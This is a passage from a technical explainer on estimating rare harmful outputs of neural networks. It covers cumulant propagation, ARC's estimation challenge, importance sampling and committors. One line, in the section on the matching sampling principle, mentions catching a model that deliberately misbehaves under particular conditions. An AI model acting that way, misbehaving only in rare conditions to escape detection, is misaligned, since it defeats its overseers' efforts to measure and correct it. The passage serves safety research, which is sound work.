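For example, if a sum has mean 0 and variance 1, applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. The slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, which are equally likely, so its average is ½. The covariance between two such neurons therefore falls to about a quarter of what it was.

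The main error comes from treating the sums as Gaussian. This error is zero in the first layer, where the inputs are Gaussian. The first ReLU's outputs are not Gaussian, so the next layer's sums are only approximately Gaussian, for the reasons above. More elaborate versions correct for this by tracking cumulants up to some order K. A third-order cumulant describes how three activations vary together beyond what their pairwise covariances imply. There are about n³ of these, so the extra accuracy takes a lot of computation, although a compressed representation reduces the running time by a factor of n.

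Cutting off the list at order K does not work on its own. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network widens. So terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need separate treatment. When the researchers removed this treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

With it, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K for a network of fixed depth. Doubling the width halves this error when K = 1 and divides it by eight when K = 3. The proof is for polynomial activation functions, but in experiments, wide enough ReLU networks also closely followed the predicted curves.

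At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat plain sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that its squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. At small widths, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

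### A rare event in a random network

The algorithm estimates an average, but it can also estimate tail probabilities. To test this, the researchers replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a function that outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3.

Cumulant propagation tracked cumulants up to the third order, using about as much computation as plain sampling with N = 5,695 runs. Sampling becomes worse than always estimating zero once the probability falls below 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, where plain sampling would need about six million runs to do as well. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, but at low enough probabilities no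 method did much better than estimating zero.

The alternatives help explain why the method worked. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled values of the last sum gave poorer estimates, mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants. Adding a third cumulant measured from samples improved the estimates, and calculating that cumulant from the weights improved them further. So the mean and variance were not enough to estimate the tail, or to tell coin tosses from exponential waiting times in the earlier example.

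This is a favourable test because the rare event is a single, nearly Gaussian sum crossing a threshold. Harmful text from a language model depends on many such sums over many steps.

### One network, or an average over networks

The result above concerns a particular network whose weights the algorithm reads. Most mathematical work on wide random networks averages over the weights instead. Hanin's *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that as the hidden layers widen, the outputs on any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian over the random choice of weights. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) proves large deviation theorems for fully connected networks, and *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) does so for convolutional ones, which apply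 the same small set of weights across an image.

These theorems are similar to Cramér's and require only the architecture and the distribution of the weights. But they describe how often randomly drawn weights produce an unusual network, while a developer whose network already has fixed weights wants to know how often that network does something unusual.

The probability of a rare output averaged over random networks can be very different from its probability in one particular network. Suppose each network's output over random inputs is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the means vary across networks as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over networks, the chance of an output above 6 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In a network whose mean is 0, the chance is about 10⁻⁹, more than 10,000 times lower. The average comes mostly from a minority of networks with unusually high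 means. Physicists call an average over the random parameters *annealed* and an average for fixed parameters *quenched*.

Getting the quenched answer takes far more information. Cumulant propagation uses every weight in the network, and an MLP of width 256 has 65,536 in each layer. It still describes the activations only partially, because it leaves out the high-order cumulants.

### Deeper networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

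In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to estimate the average activations of random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the organisers' methods break down as depth grows and that they are confident of large improvements. They allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. According to AIcrowd, the prize pool totalled $100,000.

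The networks in Phase 1 had a width of 256 and a depth of 32. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries made with help from a language model, reports that cumulant methods performed poorly at that depth. Tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from the organisers' own third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, and the method was also unstable at depth 32. A fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

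*A technique census of Phase 1* traces much of the trouble to small errors in the mean, which accumulate over all 32 layers because each layer passes them on almost unchanged. Neurons near the ReLU's threshold also contribute, because they increasingly switch on together as depth grows. A method that treats each neuron separately cannot represent this shared movement, and the argument from many weak parts holds only if movement of this kind is absent.

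The most accurate published entries mostly used improved sampling, some guided by an approximate calculation of which neurons would be on or off. However, the leaders of the public ranking had squared errors about 100 times lower than those of the best published entry and did not explain their methods. The survey therefore shows the limits of the known techniques, and some unpublished entries could use a better mechanistic method.

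According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 2 used networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. That reduces the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which should favour cumulants if ARC's conjecture about depth is right. One contestant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes an estimate that gave covariance propagation a weight of 3/4 and sampling a weight of 1/4, and did better than either alone. The entry used less than a tenth of the permitted computation, so these weights may reflect its small sample as much as the strength of cumulants.

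All of these scores measure average activations. Nobody should assume that a method that wins on averages would also win on rare events.

### What training can do to the cumulants

Leaving out high-order cumulants works for random weights because those cumulants are usually small, but they may not be small after training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network. The center's researchers had already met this problem in networks with one wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. *Competing with sampling* explains that they do not expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones.

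An artificial example shows how much means and covariances can miss. Ten independent fair bits define 1,023 features, one for each nonempty subset of the bits. Each feature is on when an odd number of the bits in its subset are 1. Every feature is on for half of all inputs, and any two are independent, so the means and covariances are the same as for 1,023 separate coin tosses, even though ten bits determine all the features.

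If the features were independent coin tosses, the number that are on would have a mean of 511.5 and a standard deviation of 16. Zero is 32 standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian approximation gives it a probability of around 10⁻²²⁴. But every feature is off when all ten bits are 0, which happens on one in 1,024 inputs. On every other input, exactly 512 features are on. Third-order cumulants would be enough to detect the dependence here, but similar constructions can match the cumulants of independent coins up to any chosen order.

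Nobody has shown that trained networks contain anything so extreme, but checking pairs of features, however carefully, would not rule it out.

ARC made one small attempt to use cumulant propagation during training. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the algorithm's estimate of the error instead of one from samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Another possible reason is that the mechanistic estimate errs in a consistent direction, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel from one training step to the next.

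For trained networks, they plan to give the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track, and to update the advice at every training step. They compare the random network to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step. They have early results for the base case and expect the inductive step to be much harder.

### Extrapolating from the activations of language models

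Wu and Hilton tested a cruder use of independence on trained one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used the task described earlier, estimating how often one particular token comes next, with inputs from eight distributions such as random Spanish text or Python code. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the events even once.

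Two of the methods fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extended it into the tail. The simpler one treated the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each sample's activations just before the final layer of weights into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples. It then assumed that the parts were independent, so that any sample's first part could be combined with any sample's second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the fraction of these that would produce the chosen token.

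The other two methods were forms of importance sampling. The first raised the probability of individual input tokens that tended to increase the chosen token's logit. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that increased the logit together.

Both forms of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the Gaussian method. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which was roughly the best plain sampling could do here. Of the two importance samplers, the one that treated tokens separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think larger models respond more to interactions between tokens.

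The scores depend only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for one ten times too high. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton also fitted a correction curve to each method's estimates, using the known probabilities of other tokens. The comparison therefore shows how well the estimates track the truth after calibration. Someone estimating the probability of an event that nobody can count would not have such known probabilities to calibrate with.

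These results suggest that uncorrelated parts of a trained model's activations are not independent enough for accurate tail estimates, although the experiment does not isolate that cause. The method also works poorly when one part contributes most of what produces the token. Extrapolation does have the advantage of not needing to find an input that causes the event. For example, if a model computed the cryptographic hash SHA-256 of its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that gave a particular 256-bit output, but treating the output as random would give a sensible probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

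### When two layers compute the same thing

Even a detailed description of each layer can fail if it omits how the layers are related. The Alignment Research Center gives an example that uses a complicated function h, whose value is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, with no recognisable pattern. The first layer of a network takes an input x and passes on x and h(x). The second layer recalculates h(x) from x and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1.

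If we model the network one layer at a time, our description after the first layer contains the distribution of x and the fact that h(x) is 1 half the time. Because h has no recognisable pattern, we treat its value as a coin toss unrelated to x. The second layer calculates h(x) again, and we treat the result as another independent coin toss. Two independent tosses agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5 when the true answer is 1.

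The error grows quickly with the number of comparisons. If a network made 30 such comparisons, each with a different function, and produced a harmful output only when all of them agreed, the estimate would be 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, even though the network would produce the harmful output every time.

Noticing that both layers calculate h would fix the problem, because one could then treat h(x) as a single coin toss that appears twice. But this requires describing the whole network at once. According to ARC, a description that allows combinations of activations that no real input could produce may predict failures in internal consistency checks that in reality always pass. A description that allows only combinations that some input does produce can give a harmful output a positive probability only by including an input that causes it, and finding one may be infeasible. ARC tentatively suggests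 working with high-level properties of the activations, such as a set of moments, without requiring that any actual distribution has all of them.

Repeated computation is common in practice. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and a language model applies the same weights for every token it writes. ARC expects this reuse to make random recurrent networks much harder than random MLPs.

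### The matching sampling principle

These failures raise the question of how much an estimator would need to know about a trained network to avoid them. ARC's answer is the matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* states in some detail. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes three things: the network's weights, an explanation of the network, and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, but no longer. The estimator must then satisfy three conditions:

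- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with that many runs.
- It is mechanistic, so it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

As the requirement stands, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a random remainder, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over contexts whose answers could not already be in the explanation. A more practical version also requires that someone can build the explanation alongside the network, in about the time training takes.

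The argument for the principle is that a network's average output should differ from a naive calculation only for a reason. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a naive calculation predicts 50%. Its parts may share inputs in a way the calculation missed, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% is an accident of their 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination directly. The Alignment Research Center concludes that an estimator that still does worse than sampling must lack a full structural explanation.

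Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard for rare events, because an estimator that always answers zero can meet it. If the true probability is p, that estimator has a squared error of p², while sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N. Answering zero therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/N, even though it gives no information about the risk. ARC's interest in the principle depends on the further expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

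ARC calls its aim "full, algorithmic understanding". The principle therefore gives reason to hope that a complete explanation could produce good tail estimates even if no human understands it, but it doesn't support relying on an incomplete one.

In random networks, cumulant propagation can discard nearly all of the high-order cumulants because the discarded terms are provably small on average over the weights. In a trained network, someone would have to find out which terms are small, and this may take most of the work of a full explanation. The result for random networks therefore doesn't show that an incomplete explanation is enough for a trained one. Some uses could tolerate a rougher answer. ARC notes that catching a model that deliberately misbehaves would require only an estimate that responds to the conditions under which the model would misbehave, not an accurate figure for accidental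 failures.

### Very small trained networks

The models in ARC's AlgZoo collection show how much the available explanations can account for. Several are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest. The researchers want to use each model's weights to calculate its accuracy on Gaussian inputs.

The researchers succeeded with a trained network that has ten parameters and takes a list of two numbers. Each pair of inputs is a point in a plane, and the correct answer changes along the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. The network's boundary is very slightly off this line, so it fails on the fairly rare inputs that fall in the narrow wedges between the two. The researchers used the weights and simple geometry to calculate that these wedges contain about one input in 13,000, very close to the error rate they measured. Plain sampling would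 have needed tens of thousands of runs for comparable accuracy.

The method checked every region of the plane in which the model behaves linearly, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and consider the model more or less understood.

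The researchers have not managed this for a model with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They can say what several of its 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent input, and others compute similar maximums with a different input left out. Using the same idea, the researchers built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's remaining neurons have dense connections that the researchers cannot interpret, and the small errors in their approximate descriptions add up.

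The Alignment Research Center would consider matching sampling on this model a "major research breakthrough". The model gives a wrong answer on about one input in 21, so a few thousand runs are enough to measure its error rate. The researchers' partial explanation accounts for much of how the model gets answers right, but does not yet yield an estimate of the error rate that is competitive with sampling.

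## Importance sampling when the event has one main route

Large deviations theory describes how a rare event happens, so we can use it to choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling. To estimate the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses, we can toss a coin with a 90% chance of heads and reweight the results. This works extremely well if the event has one main route. If the event has a second route that nobody allowed for, the estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude and still look precise.

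### Choosing the tilt

Exponential tilting by a constant k multiplies the probability of each value x by e^(kx − λ(k)), so a run of n independent parts with total T has the following weight:

weight = e^(−kT + nλ(k))

Suppose the event is that the average is at least a, so that T ≥ na. For positive k, every run in the event has a weight of at most e^(−n[ka − λ(k)]). The k that minimizes this bound is the one in the definition of the rate function, and it gives a bound of e^(−n·I(a)). This bound is only modestly larger than the probability we want to estimate, so no single run can distort the estimate much.

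Siegmund (1976) proved in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* that, for a random walk that stops at one of two barriers, a tilt of this kind is the best choice in the limit of very rare events. Suppose each step goes up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, and we want the probability that the walk gets 50 steps above its starting point before it gets 10 below. Siegmund's tilt swaps the two step probabilities. About 98% of the tilted walks then reach the top, and each of these has the same weight, (0.4/0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, however many steps it took. The probability we want is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and even an estimate from a single run has a relative error of 13%. Sadowsky (1996) unified and generalised several results of this type in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*.

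### Ninety heads with a biased coin

The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A particular sequence with h heads has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the fair coin and 0.9^h × 0.1^(100−h) under the biased one. Their ratio, the weight, is 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 90 heads, and each further head divides it by nine. About 58% of the biased runs have at least 90 heads, and the rest contribute zero to the estimate.

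The score from a single run has a relative error of about 2.3, so averaging the scores from 510 runs reduces the relative error to 10%. Plain sampling would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ runs for the same accuracy.

The bias does not have to be exactly right:

| Chance of heads on the simulated coin | Runs with at least 90 heads | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plain sampling) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
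| 0.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁷ |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 24,000 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 510 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 4,700 |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

A coin with a bias of 0.8 or 0.95 still gives a usable answer on a laptop. The bias of 0.99 in the last row is more worrying, because almost every run succeeds, yet the method needs a billion runs. Most of the true probability comes from sequences with exactly 90 heads, which this coin produces less than once in ten million runs. In 1,000 runs, the lowest number of heads would usually be 94 or 95, and the estimate would be at least thousands of times too low.

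*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses what happens when a sampler has too few runs. Too weak a tilt is easier to notice than too strong a tilt, because the runs usually produce no events. When the tilt is too strong, the runs produce plenty of events, but the sampler in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the intended one. The estimate then tends to start too low and rise towards the true value as the number of runs grows.

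### Asymptotic efficiency

Let Z be the score of one run, so that its average is p. The average of Z² can never be less than p². Under plain sampling Z is 0 or 1, and the average of Z² is p itself. Researchers call an estimator asymptotically efficient, or logarithmically efficient, if

ln E[Z²] / ln p → 2

as the event becomes rarer. For plain sampling the ratio is 1. A ratio that approaches 2 means that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.

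The right tilt has this property for the coin. No score exceeds e^(−n·I(a)), so E[Z²] is at most e^(−2n·I(a)), while p shrinks like e^(−n·I(a)). With 100 tosses, the ratio of log E[Z²] to log p is already 1.95. With 1,000 tosses, the chance of at least 900 heads is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶², and roughly 1,800 runs would estimate it to within 10%. This event is 144 orders of magnitude rarer than getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses, but estimating it to the same precision takes only three and a half times as many runs, each ten times as long.

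For more complicated systems, *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2020) gives a general framework for deciding whether a proposal is asymptotically efficient. Applying it requires a large deviations analysis of the system, but people often use importance sampling on systems that nobody has analyzed this way.

### A second way for the event to happen

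If the event also includes getting at most 15 heads, so that it becomes "at least 90 heads or at most 15 heads", its total probability is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Getting at most 15 heads is much more likely than getting at least 90, because 15 is 35 below the mean of 50 and 90 is 40 above it.

Suppose someone considers only the upper route and tosses the 0.9 coin 100 times per run, for 10,000 runs. The estimate will be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ with a standard error of 2%, but it will be roughly 16,000 times too low.

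The method is still correct on average. The 0.9 coin gives 15 heads or fewer with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶⁹, and each such run has a weight of at least 4 × 10⁵⁵. Multiplying the probability by the average weight of these runs gives 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, exactly the missing amount. But it would take about 10⁶⁸ attempts to see one such run. If one did appear in a batch of 10,000, the estimate from that batch would be at least 4 × 10⁵¹, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

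Plain sampling would produce a run with at most 15 heads about once in 4 × 10¹² attempts, which is too rare to be practical for most systems. The tilted coin would produce such runs far less often still, because making the sampler favour one route makes it less likely to take the other.

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) gives a general formula for how many runs a proposal needs: roughly e^D, where D is the relative entropy between the original distribution restricted to the event and the proposal. For the 0.9 coin, e^D is about 5 for the upper route alone and about 10⁶⁸ for the two-route event. The formula measures how well the proposal matches the whole event, but evaluating it requires knowing what the whole event looks like. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that people use importance sampling because they lack this knowledge.

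### When the recommended tilt fails

Large deviations theory would have picked the lower route and avoided the mistake above, but the tilt it recommends can also fail. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which this tilt produces an estimator whose variance shrinks more slowly than plain sampling's, grows as the event gets rarer, or is infinite. In all of them, the event can happen in more than one way.

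In the coin example, the theory recommends a bias of 0.15 for the two-route event. About 540 runs are then enough to estimate the probability of the lower route to within 10%, and the neglected upper route contributes only one part in 16,000. The estimate is good in practice, but its variance per run is about 10²⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹³ for plain sampling, because a run with 90 heads would have an enormous weight if it occurred. Choi and Glynn argue from cases like this that variance alone is not enough to judge which estimator is better, and that the answer depends on the accuracy required and the number of runs available.

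A huge variance is therefore sometimes harmless, depending on the neglected route's share of the probability. That share can be large even when the theory ranks the routes correctly. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Uniformly Recurrent Markov Chains*, tested this on a sequence of +1s and −1s. After a +1, the next value is equally likely to be either, and after a −1 it is always +1. The event is that 60 values average at least ½ (the upper route, with probability 2.44%) or at most ⅙ (the lower route, 0.83%). Its total probability is 3.27%, which is common enough to calculate exactly and to check by plain sampling.

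They tilted towards the upper route, as the theory recommends, and repeated the experiment four times with 10,000 runs each. Three of the estimates were 2.41%, 2.48% and 2.44%, with standard errors of 0.04 percentage points. These are good estimates of the upper route's contribution, but none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The fourth estimate was 16.71%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. One "rogue" run had taken the lower route, and its huge weight supplied over 99% of the estimated second moment. Anyone comparing the four results might well have discarded the fourth as a glitch, although it was the only one with any information about the lower route.

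With 240 values instead of 60, the lower route mattered less, and the same tilt gave an estimate only about 5% too low. The error does not always shrink so quickly. Dupuis and Wang also simulated two queues in series, each with limited waiting room, and estimated the chance that either was full for an unusually large share of 50 steps. The true probability was 5.15 × 10⁻⁹. The recommended tilt gave 0.83 × 10⁻⁹, about six times too low, with a standard error of 0.03 × 10⁻⁹. The route with the lowest rate apparently supplied only a sixth of the probability, because 50 steps were too few for it to dominate. Dupuis, Sezer and Wang also note in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Queueing Networks* that a fixed tilt can fail for networks as simple as two queues in series.

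### Mixtures and tilts that change during a run

If we know about both routes, the repair is easy. Before each run of 100 tosses, choose the 0.9 coin or the 0.15 coin with equal probability, and use it for the whole run. (Choosing again before every toss would amount to using a coin with a bias of 0.525, which is useless here.) The weight becomes

weight = P(x) / [½Q₁(x) + ½Q₂(x)]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the probabilities of the run under the two coins. A run's weight can now be at most twice what it would be under whichever coin suits it better, so the rogue runs disappear. About 1,200 runs estimate the two-route event to within 10%. That is roughly twice as many as the 0.15 coin needs for its own route, a small price for covering the other.

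Glasserman and Wang's alternative estimators also give explicit weight to the less likely routes. In *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, Chan and Lai (2007) studied Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples and proved that suitable mixtures of tilts are asymptotically efficient.

The other remedy is to recompute the tilt at every step, as Dupuis and Wang do, aiming for the most likely way to reach the event from the current state. Suppose the first ten tosses in the coin example give nine heads. The run now needs 81 heads from the remaining 90 tosses to reach the upper part of the event, or at most six to reach the lower part. The upper part is more likely, so the next toss uses a coin with a bias of 81/90, or 0.9. If the first ten tosses had given five heads, the lower part would be more likely, and the bias would be 10/90, or about 0.11.

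Dupuis and Wang analyse this as a game in which one player chooses the tilts to keep the variance low, and a stronger opponent steers the run to where the weights increase the variance most. A state-dependent tilt lets the first player respond to each of the opponent's moves instead of committing to every move in advance, as a fixed tilt requires. They proved that asymptotically efficient state-dependent schemes exist under mild conditions on the event.

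In the test with +1s and −1s, the state-dependent scheme gave estimates between 3.17% and 3.35%, close to the true 3.27%. It was no more precise than plain sampling at that size, but with 240 values it estimated a probability of 6.35 × 10⁻⁶ to within about 1%, while plain sampling produced no events in 10,000 runs. For the queues, it gave an estimate of 4.82 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 0.18 × 10⁻⁹.

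Recomputing the best tilt at every step can take a lot of computation. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, describe a method that needs less and combines the two remedies. It uses a short list of fixed tilts, one for each route, and chooses among them at random at every step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. With two tilts and 20,000 runs, their estimate for the queues was 5.05 × 10⁻⁹.

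### How much one has to know about the routes

Tilting works from partial understanding when the event has few main routes and all of them are known. Dupuis and Wang state a precise condition for averages of many steps. If each possible average is a point in space, a finite number of half-spaces (each being everything on one side of a flat boundary) must together cover the event, and none may contain a point more likely than the event's most likely point. One tilt for each half-space is then enough.

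A convex event, meaning one with no dents or gaps, needs only one tilt. In one test, the event was that the average of 100 random two-dimensional steps fell inside a particular disc. Using a single tilt, 20,000 runs gave an estimated probability of 5.44 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with the exact value of 5.36 × 10⁻²⁴. The two-route coin event needs two half-spaces, one for high counts and one for low counts.

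Finding the half-spaces is generally the hard part. An earlier method also divided the event into pieces and gave each piece its own tilt, but Dupuis and Wang point out that there is no general way to find a suitable division. State-dependent tilts don't remove the difficulty, because computing the next tilt involves searching the whole event for its easiest part, which requires a searchable description of the event.

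An event that is easy to describe may also need too many pieces. Suppose the event is that the average lies far from the origin in any direction. In two dimensions, this is the region outside a circle, and a dozen half-planes with edges slightly inside the circle cover it with a modest loss of efficiency. In hundreds of dimensions, covering it takes an astronomical number of half-spaces.

For each route, however, the sampler needs only a rough direction, as the results for biases of 0.8 and 0.95 show. It doesn't need a list of the trillions of sequences with exactly 90 heads. Structural engineers rely on something similar when they search for the design point, the most likely combination of conditions at which a structure fails.

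Nobody has a list of the kinds of prompt that lead a language model to a particular harmful output. Wu and Hilton's token-by-token importance sampler works much like a single tilt, so it could miss tokens that matter only in combination. Learning a proposal from the model's own behaviour can replace some of the missing knowledge, but only for routes that the learning procedure encounters.

### Why the sample cannot reveal a missed route

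The usual check is the estimated variance, but it can be small even when the estimate is wrong, as Dupuis and Wang's three results show. The large weights that would raise the variance belong to runs that have not been sampled.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a more general result about the rule of stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. There is a number of runs, depending only on the tolerance, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it on any problem of bounded size. They call this absurd, because the number of runs actually needed can be arbitrarily large. The number in the theorem is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result is theoretical rather than practical, but the same failure occurs in the coin example with 10,000 runs.

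A more sophisticated statistic would not help. Suppose we use the 0.9 coin for both events, "at least 90 heads" and "at least 90 heads or at most 15". Every run gets the same score under both definitions unless it has at most 15 heads, and the probability of seeing such a run in 10,000 is about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁵. Without one, any diagnostic calculated from the scores and weights gives the same result for both events, although one estimate is accurate and the other is 16,000 times too low.

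Checking whether the weights of all runs, including those outside the event, average to 1, as they should in theory, would not separate accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. With the 0.9 coin, the weights would average to a tiny fraction of 1 even for the accurate estimate, because the sampler never produces runs in the typical region around 50 heads. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), an earlier version of Chatterjee and Diaconis's paper, makes the related point that a check which is itself an importance sampling estimate is unlikely to show whether importance sampling has worked.

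Mixing in some plain sampling gives a little protection against missed routes. If half of 10,000 runs use the fair coin and none of those 5,000 lands in the event, the event's total probability, including any missed routes, is probably below 6 in 10,000. Plain sampling alone could do at least as well, and this bound can't distinguish a probability near 10⁻¹³ from one near 10⁻¹⁷. Choi and Glynn find that such a mixture beats the tilt alone only at very large numbers of runs. At smaller probabilities, confidence that no route was missed has to come from knowledge of the problem rather than from the sample. For example, a count of heads can be unusual only by being too high or too low, so two tilts are certain to cover every route.

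## Progress measures in statistical mechanics

Two tilts were enough for the coin, but a molecule with thousands of atoms can change in more ways than anyone can list. Chemists and physicists therefore choose a progress measure, a quantity they can compute midway through a simulation to see how close the system is to the event, and use most of their computing time on the runs that have made progress.

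### Free-energy barriers

Molecular simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A protein may take a millisecond or more to change shape, so a plain simulation could need 10¹² steps to produce the change once. The protein spends nearly all of this time vibrating around one stable shape, A. The move to the new shape, B, is brief.

Physicists call the progress measure for such a change a reaction coordinate. It might be the distance between two parts of the protein. Let P(s) be the probability that the coordinate has the value s once the molecule has settled down at temperature T. The free energy at s is then

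F(s) = −k_B·T·ln P(s)

Unlikely values have a high free energy, so A and B are valleys with a barrier between them. Free energy resembles the height of the landscape in the earlier example of the ball, except that it also depends on how many arrangements of the atoms share the same s. (Ninety heads are more likely than a hundred for a similar reason.)

Freezing is a simple example. In a liquid slightly below its freezing point, tiny crystals keep forming and melting. Each molecule that joins a crystal lowers the free energy, but the surface between crystal and liquid raises it. For a crystal of n molecules, a standard approximation with illustrative numbers is

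F(n) = −0.4n + 3n^(2/3)

in units of k_B·T. The surface term is larger at first, so F rises to a peak of 25 at n = 125 and then falls. A crystal of 125 molecules is therefore e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times less likely than no crystal at all. Smaller crystals tend to melt, and larger ones tend to grow until the whole liquid has frozen.

### The committor

The committor of a state is the probability that a system starting there will reach B before A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) notes that the state generally has to include the atoms' velocities as well as their positions. For a language model, the state would be the prompt and the text so far, and the committor would be the probability that the finished text is harmful.

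We can calculate a committor for the random walk that Siegmund's tilt handled so well, which steps up with probability 0.4 and starts 10 steps above one barrier and 50 below the other. Let q(h) be the chance of reaching the upper barrier first from a height h above the lower one. One step later the walk is at h + 1 or h − 1, so

q(h) = 0.4·q(h + 1) + 0.6·q(h − 1)

with q(0) = 0 and q(60) = 1. The solution is q(h) = (1.5^h − 1)/(1.5⁶⁰ − 1), which gives q(10) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

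The committor at the starting point is thus the probability we wanted. It also gives a perfect proposal for importance sampling, in which we multiply the probability of each step by q(new height)/q(old height). By the equation above, the altered probabilities still add up to 1. No run can reach the lower barrier, because q is zero there. When we multiply the weights of successive steps, everything cancels except q(10)/q(60), so every run has a weight of exactly p. From the starting point, this proposal steps up with probability 0.6035. Siegmund's tilt is nearly perfect because it uses a close value, 0.6, throughout.

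For a molecule, the same reasoning leads to a differential equation with one variable per atomic coordinate. A molecule of 100 atoms has 300 coordinates, so a grid with ten points per coordinate would have 10³⁰⁰ points. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) points out that finding the committor is typically much harder than estimating a single rare probability. *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) made a similar observation about the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

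In practice, people use a rough substitute for the committor. For some methods, it only has to rank states in nearly the same order as the committor does. In the random walk, height ranks them perfectly, although it is a very poor estimate of the committor's value. Halfway up, at h = 30, the committor is only 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### Umbrella sampling

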